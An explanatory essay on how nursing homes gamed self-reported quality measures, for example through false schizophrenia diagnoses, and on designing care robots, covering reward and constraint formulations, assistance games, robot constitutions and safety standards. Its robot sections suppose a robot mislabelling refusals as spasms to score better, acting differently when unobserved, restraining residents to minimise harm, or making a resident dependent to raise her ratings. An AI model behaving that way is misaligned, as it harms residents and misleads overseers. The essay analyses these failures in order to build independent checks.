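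Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, and none has an exempt condition. The home's rate is 20%. If staff then record schizophrenia for 15 of the 20, those 15 drop out of the calculation. The rate falls to 5 out of 85, or 5.9%, even though residents are taking as much medication as before.

National figures suggest that something like this was happening. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) counted residents aged 65 and over who were reported by their homes as having schizophrenia but had no such diagnosis in their recent Medicare records. The number rose 194%, from 6,465 in 2015 to 19,009 in 2019. One five-star home reported schizophrenia in 36 residents, but only 3 had a matching Medicare record.

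Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, found errors in both parts of the calculation, and both errors made nursing homes look better. In 2018 and 2019, homes reported only 87.8% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in pharmacy claims. Medicare claims supported only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported.

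A diagnosis may be correct even if no claim supports it. A doctor may not have billed for a long-standing illness that year, and records from private Medicare plans are often incomplete. These gaps are unlikely to explain why the number of unsupported diagnoses nearly tripled in four years, but claims data can't show what staff were thinking.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviews 40 CMS inspections from 2018 to 2021, including surveyors' interviews with staff. One director of nursing told surveyors that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". In another home, the published rate of antipsychotic use fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnosis. Some homes had software that alerted nurses whenever a resident on an antipsychotic lacked a schizophrenia diagnosis. Others sent CMS false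 assessments, submitted as corrections, to replace accurate ones. Company officials told staff at two homes to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and alcoholism. Some employees objected but couldn't stop the practice.

False diagnoses also got past the pharmacists who review each resident's drugs every month and the surveyors, because both look for a diagnosis that justifies the drugs. One medical director admitted changing diagnoses so that surveyors would not cite the home. Residents with dementia went without suitable treatment, and some families did not know that their relative's record listed schizophrenia. HHS OIG chose these 40 inspections partly because they involved such problems, so the review can't show how common the practice was.

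### Other drugs and a new measure

Homes could also improve their rate by switching to sedating drugs that the measure didn't count. HHS OIG found that between 2011 and 2019, the share of long-stay residents prescribed an antipsychotic fell from 31% to 22%, while the share prescribed an anticonvulsant, a type of drug developed for epilepsy, rose from 28% to 40%. The share prescribed any psychotropic drug, under HHS OIG's broad definition, stayed at about 80%.

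Part of that rise may have been medically appropriate, since doctors also prescribe anticonvulsants for nerve pain, and HHS OIG did not judge whether residents needed them. But there are also signs of deliberate substitution. Advisory Board (2021), a healthcare research company, summarised a *New York Times* investigation into Depakote, a brand of valproate. A whistle-blower lawsuit alleged that Depakote's former manufacturer had promoted it to nursing homes as a way round the rules on chemical restraint. The national figures can't show how many homes, if any, acted on such advice.

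Since 28 January 2026, CMS has calculated the antipsychotic measure from pharmacy and medical claims as well as the homes' assessments. A diagnosis now exempts a resident from the measure only if claims support it. CMS expected the change to raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, so the old measure missed about one in seven of the residents the new one counts.

The new measure also has faults. Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* explains that the measure counts a prescription once a pharmacy fills it for a resident. If a resident returns from hospital with an order for an antipsychotic, and the pharmacy delivers the drug before her doctor cancels the order, she counts against the home even if she never takes it. The first version also counted some residents with a real history of schizophrenia, according to *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic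 Measure Calculation*, a notice from WHCA, a care providers' association. CMS planned to correct that in April.

Medical claims aren't fully independent of the home either. Some of the false diagnoses came from medical directors, who could also put them on a bill. Billing Medicare on a false diagnosis carries greater legal risk than ticking a box on an assessment, so presumably fewer doctors will do it. The measure also still doesn't count anticonvulsants.

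### Did drugs replace physical restraint?

The long decline in physical restraint continued after 2007, and by 2016 homes restrained about 1% of residents, according to Long Term Care Community Coalition (2018). During part of that decline, antipsychotic use rose. Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues (2020), in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign*, report that it grew rapidly in the 2000s and reached 23.9% of residents by 2011. Drug companies were marketing newer antipsychotics heavily in those years, so the increase does not by itself show that homes were replacing physical restraints with drugs.

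The best evidence comes from comparing homes that had to publish their restraint rates with homes that did not. Researchers did this for 4,258 homes in six states from 1999 to 2008, looking only at residents with severe cognitive impairment:

| Change, in percentage points | Homes that had to publish | Other homes |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in physical restraints | −8.3 | −3.3 |
| Residents on antipsychotics | +4.5 | +2.9 |

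If publication explains the differences, it reduced restraint use by an extra five residents in every hundred and increased antipsychotic use by an extra 1.6, or about one more resident on antipsychotics for every three fewer in restraints. That 1.6 is about 36% of the total rise in antipsychotic use in the homes that published. So publication probably caused some substitution of antipsychotics for restraints, but most of the rise had other causes.

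The comparison has weak points. Homes that didn't have to publish were probably smaller, and their prescribing might have changed differently anyway. The figures are averages, so they can't show that the residents whose belts were removed were the ones given the drugs. They also come from the homes' own assessments, and a home that had to publish its restraint rate had a reason to understate it.

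Reducing restraint doesn't have to lead to more prescribing. In the trials that Möhler and colleagues reviewed, homes that changed their policies and trained staff used less restraint, with probably no difference in prescribing. They taught carers what to do instead of using a belt, whereas managers learn from a published rate only that they should use fewer belts.

### Why self-reported numbers went wrong

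In each of these cases the home wrote the record and gained from reporting a low number. It could lower the number by giving better care or, more cheaply, by leaving something out of the record. For antipsychotics, the home also decided which residents were exempt. Exemptions are particularly useful to a dishonest manager because each false entry looks like a medical judgement, and an outsider has to examine the resident or her history to challenge it.

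False reporting can develop without anyone planning a fraud. Suppose a nurse is unsure whether to code Mrs A's fall as one with "major injury". If she does, her manager asks questions, and if she doesn't, nobody says anything. After a few years of this, the home's staff may all code doubtful cases as less serious without thinking of it as lying.

A second source is useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first. Hospital and pharmacy claims exposed the nursing homes' reporting errors because the hospitals and pharmacies that filed them had different incentives from the nursing homes. A hospital records a broken hip to get paid for treating it, and gains nothing by protecting a nursing home's star rating. Hospitals are no more honest than nursing homes and have been known to exaggerate how ill their patients are, but that exaggeration doesn't hide a nursing home's falls.

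Billing claims also omit some harms. They include Mrs A's fall only if she goes to hospital, and they never record that she was frightened in the bath.

### What measures and inspections can still do

These failures don't show that publishing measures was a mistake. The fall in antipsychotic use was partly real, since it also appears in pharmacy claims, which the homes don't write. *The effects of antipsychotic quality reporting on antipsychotic and psychoactive medication use* compared homes that had to publish their rates with homes that did not, using 40,415 inspections before and after July 2012. Use of antipsychotics, sleeping pills and psychoactive drugs overall declined after publication began. This seems to conflict with HHS OIG's steady 80%, but the comparison covers only the first eighteen months, while HHS OIG counted 19 categories of drug over nine years.

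*Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* cites earlier research that found improvements in pain, walking and the use of restraints after CMS began publishing measures, largely because homes had changed their care. Even the discredited star ratings carry some information, since HHS OIG used hospital claims to count serious falls and found more of them in homes with lower quality ratings and fewer nurses. Auditors could expose the false numbers only because homes had to report numbers. If CMS had merely asked each home to "avoid unnecessary sedation", auditors would have had nothing to compare with the pharmacy's records.

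Inspections couldn't simply replace the measures either. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined cases in which federal surveyors had reinspected a home soon after a state team. The state team had failed to cite at least one deficiency involving actual harm or immediate jeopardy in about 15% of these cases, and at least one with the potential for more than minimal harm in about 70%. Those figures are old, but they show how easily surveyors can understate a problem, especially when a resident can't explain what happened to her.

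States also differ in how strictly they inspect. CMS's *Five Star Quality Rating System Technical Users' Guide* (2026) explains that CMS allows for this by setting separate thresholds for inspection stars in each state. A family can therefore use these stars to compare two homes in Ohio, but not a home in Ohio with one in Vermont. The procedures in CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) took effect in spring 2026. They set a minimum time on site and are meant to make investigations more consistent.

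Funding also limits inspections. The federal inspection budget has been flat since 2015, while complaint investigations have risen by more than 20%. During the pandemic CMS suspended standard inspections for over a year. The backlog left some ratings based partly on inspections that were nearly four years old or older, so in July 2025 CMS stopped counting the oldest of the three inspections it had used in ratings.

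In response to the schizophrenia review, CMS correctly pointed out that its own surveyors had uncovered the cases. Claims data showed which diagnoses lacked support, but only interviews established that staff had invented them. The two methods work best together, when surveyors use data from outside the home to decide where to look and whom to question.

### A robot that records its own conduct

A care robot will usually write the first account of what it did. In some ways this is an improvement, because the robot can record every force and movement to the millisecond, while a tired carer writes "washed, settled" at the end of a shift. But the same program that washes Mrs A may also decide whether to record her movement as a refusal. The robot would then be reporting on its own care, as a nursing home does when it submits its own quality data.

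Suppose the designers allow the robot to keep hold of Mrs A during a spasm but not when she refuses, and they score it on how rarely it holds her against her will. The robot's own software classifies which struggles are spasms. If the designers use those labels to score the robot during training, it will score better by labelling more struggles as spasms, even if it holds her just as often. "Spasm" would then play the same role as "schizophrenia" did in the antipsychotic measure. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever raises the score.

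Some of a robot's records need a second source more than others. Battery level and distance travelled hardly matter. The following do, because a mistake could hide harm to a resident:

| Robot's record | How it could mislead | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| "Wash completed" | The robot wiped only the easy areas | A nurse's skin check on a random day |
| Highest force on the body | The software smooths out short peaks | Raw sensor data that the robot's program can't alter, and a check for bruises |
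| "No falls" | The robot took a fall for sitting down | Nursing notes and hospital records |
| "No refusal" | The robot labelled a refusal as a spasm or as noise | A person who watches some of the washes, and Mrs A |
| "Emergency hold" | The robot used the exemption too freely | A carer's review of every such hold |

The robot should save its sensor data before its software interprets them, and someone other than the manager whose bonus depends on the results should control access to the data. If Mrs A has refused to let the home store video, a person will have to attend some of her washes instead.

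Checking a random sample of washes is enough if the sample is large. Suppose the robot ignores a refusal in 5% of washes. If a nurse checks 10 washes chosen at random, the chance that she sees at least one ignored refusal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 30 checks, the chance rises to 79%. This assumes that she recognises every ignored refusal she sees, and that the robot behaves the same whether or not she is watching. The robot's program should therefore receive no signal about which washes she will check, just as a home gets no notice of an inspection.

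A random sample of washes would probably miss rare events such as emergency holds, so a carer needs to review each one. The home should also compare how often different robots and wards record them. A robot that records ten times as many spasms as the others may be looking after residents with a neurological disease, or it may have learned to record false spasms so that it can hold residents and finish washes.

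The home can't learn from any of these sources whether Mrs A minded. A skin check would find no bruise if the robot held her gently while she begged it to stop. CMS's surveyors ask residents how an alarm or a chair makes them feel because the records often leave this out, as they did for the man in the beanbag chair.

Someone Mrs A trusts, not the robot, should ask her whether she enjoyed her wash. If the robot asks and logs the reply, it is reporting on itself again, and she may say yes to be polite or to make it go away. The person should ask soon after the wash, while she may still remember it, and show her the flannel or a picture of the robot. TW's case showed that some residents voice their objections only to outsiders, so a visitor or an advocate should ask as well. If she can't answer in words, the person asking can watch how she reacts when the robot next comes in.

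## Writing care goals for a machine

Records can show the next morning that a robot kept Mrs A in bed when she wanted to get up. To prevent that, a designer has to build a limit into how the robot chooses its actions. The designer can set numerical penalties and limits, have the robot learn its goal from Mrs A, or give written rules to a language model. Technical standards add further requirements. Each approach gives her some protection against restraint, neglect or ignored refusals, but none covers all three.

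### A walk to the toilet at night

Suppose Mrs A gets out of bed at two in the morning to go to the toilet. The robot in her room can let her go alone, go with her or stand in her way. The designer has set the harm of a fall at 100 and added the other harms listed below. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the robot does | Expected harm from a fall | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her go alone | 5% × 100 = 5 | None | 5 |
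| Goes with her | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2 for the robot's time | 4 |
| Blocks her | 0 | 3 for restricting her | 3 |

A robot that minimises the total will block her. The designer could raise the penalty for restricting her to 4.5, and the robot would then go with her. But if she grows frailer and both fall risks double, the total is 10 if she goes alone and 6 if the robot goes with her, so the robot blocks her again. The same problem arises with any finite penalty, and the frailest residents lose their freedom first because walking is riskiest for them.

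If the designer removes blocking from the robot's options, the robot goes with her, because the penalty for that is 4 and the penalty for letting her go alone is 5. On a busy night, however, the penalty for using the robot's time may rise from 2 to 4. Going with her then carries a total penalty of 6, so the robot stays where it is. It hasn't restrained anyone, but it has left a woman who needs an arm to hold to walk alone in the dark. The designer therefore has to add a duty against neglect to the ban on restraint.

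### Limits on average and limits every time

Engineers usually write such goals as a *constrained Markov decision process*. The robot looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], while keeping E[Σ γᵗ *c*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every *i*.

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the robot's action, *r* is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Each *c*ᵢ is a separate kind of cost with its own limit *d*ᵢ, and E is the average over everything that might happen. A high reward can't make up for exceeding a limit.

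Suppose one cost is 1 whenever the robot blocks Mrs A and 0 otherwise, and its limit is zero. Because this cost is never negative, it can average zero only if the robot never blocks her, so the limit is a complete ban. Fall risk can't have a limit of zero, because every walk carries some risk. If the designer sets the fall-risk limit at 3%, walking with the robot is acceptable but walking alone is not, however much the robot's time costs.

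That works only if the 3% limit applies to each walk. The formula limits the average risk, so a robot could let her go alone on one night in three and still meet the limit, since (5 + 2 + 2)/3 = 3%. When the penalty for the robot's time is 4, this policy has the lowest penalty within the limit, so a well-trained robot would adopt it.

A limit on risk can also make a robot override a refusal. Mrs A's neighbour with the broken hip has a clear mind and may tell the robot to stay behind, but a robot that has to keep his risk below 3% can't obey him. It makes more sense to define the duty by the help the robot provides, which is also how American rules define neglect. The robot should go with anyone likely to need help unless they decline. If Mrs A declines and may not understand the danger, the robot can light the way, follow at a distance and call a carer.

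Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. If the robot is halfway through lifting someone else when Mrs A gets up, it can't go with her. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot will do in that case, and calling a carer is the obvious choice. If this happens every night, the home has too few staff.

Constraints are the best of these methods for preventing restraint, and they can also make a robot respect a refusal or fulfil a duty to help. But the program must first recognise that a robot standing in a doorway is blocking someone, or that a push is a refusal, and the formula doesn't help with that.

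### Constraints in hands-on care

A robot that touches people has to apply its limits many times a second. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for feeding, bathing, grooming and preparing meals. Each constraint specifies a part of the robot, something in the room, a quantity to measure and a threshold. The designers fix the *hard* constraints, such as keeping 10 cm away from people while cutting food. A language model writes the *soft* ones for each task, such as not blocking the person's view of the television.

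The program turns each constraint into a number *h*, called a *control barrier function*, that is zero or more when the robot is within the limit. For the cutting rule, *h* is the robot's distance from the person minus 10 cm. The program then limits how fast *h* may shrink, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero. If *h* may fall by at most 2*h* per second, for example, a robot 30 cm away can approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 15 cm it has to slow to 10 cm per second, and at 10 cm it can't come any closer. The program considers only movements that respect the hard constraints, and picks the one that best balances the robot's planned movement against the soft constraints. It can break a soft constraint, but the penalty rises with the square of the violation.

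In simulation, the robot satisfied all its constraints 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 75% of the time when bathing someone in a bath chair and 66% when bathing them in bed. Giving it perfect information about the room raised the bed-bathing figure only to 74%, so better cameras would help only a little. The percentages include soft constraints, so many of the lapses may have been harmless. Wu and colleagues tested real robots only on feeding and preparing meals, with five participants in each scenario, all aged 20 to 26.

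The system can measure distance, region, orientation and velocity. A region constraint could prevent one kind of restraint by keeping the robot's arm out of the space in front of a seated resident. A distance constraint would not prevent it, because an arm 12 cm from her lap still keeps her in the chair. The system is less suited to handling refusals because it treats the user's wishes as soft constraints. If Mrs A doesn't want her face wiped, the robot may wipe it anyway when that makes the task easier to complete.

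It can't yet express most duties against neglect either. Its constraints apply at every moment of a task, and Wu and colleagues leave rules containing "eventually" or "until" to future work. "Change her pad within half an hour" is an "eventually" rule. The limit also affects rules about refusals, such as "Do not start washing again until she agrees."

### Exceptions that need a person's permission

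A complete ban on restraint is stricter than the law, which allows exceptions. A programmer can't define those exceptions in advance with a list of symptoms or a "medical symptom: yes" entry in a person's record, because a symptom that justifies mitts tonight may not justify a belt, or even the mitts tomorrow.

"Best interest" is even harder to code, because English law lists what carers must consider but doesn't say how much weight to give each factor. A coded exemption would also be open to the kind of abuse that false schizophrenia diagnoses made possible, because anyone who could change the entry could switch off the protection.

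The robot should therefore have to get permission from a person who is entitled to give it and will answer for the decision. The permission should state:

- who gives it, and on whose medical order if the law requires one
- which resident and which measure it covers
- the reason, including what staff have already tried
- when it expires, and what would end it sooner.

If permission to restrain a resident has an expiry time, the restraint ends even if staff forget about it. Without one, permission given on a single bad night could last for months. The 14-day limit on "as needed" psychotropic drugs works the same way, but a few minutes would be more reasonable for a robot holding someone. The robot must not be able to renew the permission itself, and whoever renews it should see the resident first. If the permission expires while the robot is holding a resident in the air, the robot should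 lower her to safety before letting go, as in an interrupted transfer.

If the robot asks for permission to restrain someone and nobody answers, it should take that as a no. It can still stay with Mrs A, talk to her and call the next person on a list, perhaps the nurse after two minutes and the on-call manager after five.

Having the robot ask permission works badly if carers approve everything. A carer who gets thirty requests a night will soon press "yes" without looking, so the robot should ask only when someone has to make a judgment. It should also word each request so that the carer knows what the resident needs. "Mrs A is trying to get to the toilet. Can you come?" does this, while "Mrs A may fall. Keep her seated?" encourages the carer to just say yes.

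### Learning the goal from the person

So far the designer has decided what Mrs A's goals are, but in an *assistance game* the robot has to learn them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, represented by a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does. Because the reward is shared, both benefit when the robot learns what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach it.

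In such a game, a push is evidence about what Mrs A wants, whereas the controller that tightened its grip treated it as a disturbance. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that she wants a wash. She pushes the flannel away, which she would do 10% of the time if she wanted the wash and 70% of the time if she didn't. The probability that she wants it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%, and the robot stops. But if the robot had started at 99%, the probability would fall only to 93%, and it would carry on washing her. The robot therefore still needs a constraint that makes it stop when she clearly refuses, however high its estimate that she wants the wash.

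Later work has made these games much larger. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own assistant, which helps someone build in the video game Minecraft, has to allow for about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the person's action before choosing its own. The person also keeps track of what the robot believes and acts partly to correct it. Someone planning a house in Minecraft might do that, but Mrs A may not be able to, because she may not remember having met the robot.

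These games also assume that the person's goal stays the same. Mrs A may want a wash at ten, refuse it at half past and want it again when her favourite carer arrives. A robot that treats all this as evidence of one fixed wish will wrongly conclude that she is lukewarm about washing. It could give recent behaviour more weight, but then one bad morning might outweigh a lifetime of careful grooming.

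The robot may also change what Mrs A wants. Suppose it learns from her monthly ratings of her mornings. If it helps her wash herself, she rates them 6 out of 10 every month. If it washes her instead, she rates them 4 in the first month, but then she loses the habit of washing herself and rates them 8. Over a year, helping her scores 72, while washing her scores 4 + 11 × 8 = 92. A robot that maximises her ratings over the year will make her dependent, and she will say she is satisfied. A nursing home that did this would probably breach the American rule against avoidable decline.

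There may be no simple way to define a good goal for an AI system whose users' preferences can change. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions, and each either allowed the system to influence people in ways they would not want or made it too cautious.

Other people also have wishes about Mrs A's care. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that act for several people at once, including a simple case in which the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. Suppose a walk at night is worth 3 to Mrs A and −2 each to her daughter and the night carer, who both worry about a fall. The sum is −1, so the robot keeps her in bed. The law gives these people different kinds of authority over her care, but adding up their payoffs leaves those differences out.

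Fickinger and colleagues also warn that people may misrepresent their wishes to get their way. They examine how much this temptation weakens when people have to show their preferences through actions that require some sacrifice. A daughter who tells the robot that her mother must stay in bed makes no such sacrifice, because her mother is the one who has to lie there.

Unlike most of the published reward functions, assistance games give the robot a reason to take refusals seriously. They don't rule out restraint, because a robot that is sure Mrs A wants safety above all may hold her down. They also do little about needs that she doesn't show. If she sits still because her hip hurts, the robot may infer only that she likes sitting.

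### Rules for a language model

A designer can also write the rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a *robot constitution*. The designer puts it at the start of a language model's instructions, and the model checks whether each proposed action would break a rule.

Models generated most of the constitutions automatically. Given a picture from a robot's camera, a model proposed adding a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator then added the hazard to the picture. The model described good and bad actions in the new scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. To improve a rule, a model generated a case in which the rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule, and repeated the process.

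Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm instead. This lets the surgeon operate, but it turns a constraint back into a weighted sum, so a night robot following it might decide to keep Mrs A in bed.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgments of whether instructions are undesirable with people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 87.7% of the time with the best constitution and 83.6% with none. The gain is small, and the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still follow any constitution it had, agreement was 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without. The published top score of 84.3% is the average of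 the ordinary and swapped tests.

The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so few nurses would check it. A constitution of fewer than 1,000 characters, based on the idea of a good person, scored 88.8% in the ordinary test but only 61.3% in the swapped one. A short constitution therefore seems enough if the model's own judgment is sound.

One of the generated constitutions instructs the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions" and to ask supervisors about unfamiliar situations. In principle, this protects refusals better than a weighted sum does. Taken literally, it would also stop the robot from catching Mrs A when she trips, and if only informed consent counts, the robot might never be allowed to wash her. In a live demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Pro decided that nobody should cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile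 items. That model is now old, and current ones would probably allow it, but someone would still have to specify whether holding out an arm counts as consent. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research only, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

Neglect is harder to catch this way, because the model checks proposed actions. Some of the test instructions are omissions, such as leaving a wet floor without a warning sign, but Mrs A can be left thirsty without anyone proposing it.

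A later version of the benchmark comes closer to testing for neglect. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) showed models short generated videos and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos. In another test, models had to choose objects in a picture without breaking a stated limit, such as the heaviest load the robot could lift. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. After extra training on only 200 examples, one model broke the limit less often than any of the others.

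Newer models will probably do better on these tests, but better scores wouldn't show that a robot respects residents' freedom. For example, one test question is whether an action makes an injury more or less likely, and a model could reasonably answer that strapping Mrs A into a chair makes a fall less likely.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and, newly, whether it asks for human intervention when it is uncertain. This is close to the permission system described above. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company released another benchmark in November, which tests whether a robot resists attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

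Google DeepMind's July model also stops the robot when someone comes close. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the robot resumes work only once the space is empty. The rule makes sense for tidying a room, but a robot that followed it could never wash or lift anyone.

The October survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) concludes that robots in specialised settings need knowledge of their field as well as general common sense about safety. For care robots, that should include test cases about belts, missed drinks and refused washes, preferably written with nurses and residents.

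### What the technical standards cover

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that in an earlier version of its models, stopping for people was not "a guaranteed safety-rated system". Safety engineers give each protective function, such as an emergency stop, a performance level that limits how often it may fail. At level d, which is common for robots, the function must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously in any hour. The language model with the best constitution disagreed with people about one instruction in eight. The two figures measure different things, but they show why a language model shouldn't be the only safeguard against a robot crushing someone.

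Two international standards are particularly relevant to care robots. IEC's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) covers how well assisted-living robots perform tasks in people's homes, including monitoring, reminders, emergency alarms and help with moving about. It excludes safety requirements and robots for medical purposes. Good alarms and reminders make neglect less likely, but someone still has to check that Mrs A drank the water.

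The other standard, ISO 13482, covers safety. The first edition dates from 2014, and in June 2026 ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the second as a final draft awaiting approval. An earlier draft of the second edition (ISO, 2024) has sections on collisions, power failure, physical contact, mental stress and a robot's autonomous decisions. For most hazards, it calls for a design that avoids the danger, then safeguards, then instructions to users, and finally tests that these measures work. It also tells designers to consider whether the measurements in some of the standards it relies on suit older people.

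The draft standard doesn't apply to medical devices and sets no requirements for transporting people. Many countries regulate patient lifts as medical devices, so the standard may not cover a robot that carries Mrs A from her bed to her wheelchair, although that is one of the most dangerous tasks a care robot could do. Research has a similar bias towards physical injury. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less work on standards or on social and ethical questions.

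The standard mainly addresses harm caused by a robot's actions, so it is of little help against neglect. It could help with restraint where being trapped causes injury or mental stress, but it might allow a robot arm that gently pens Mrs A in. It is weaker still on refusal. The 2024 draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, so a robot that kept washing Mrs A's arm while she pushed the robot away could still be making allowed contact.
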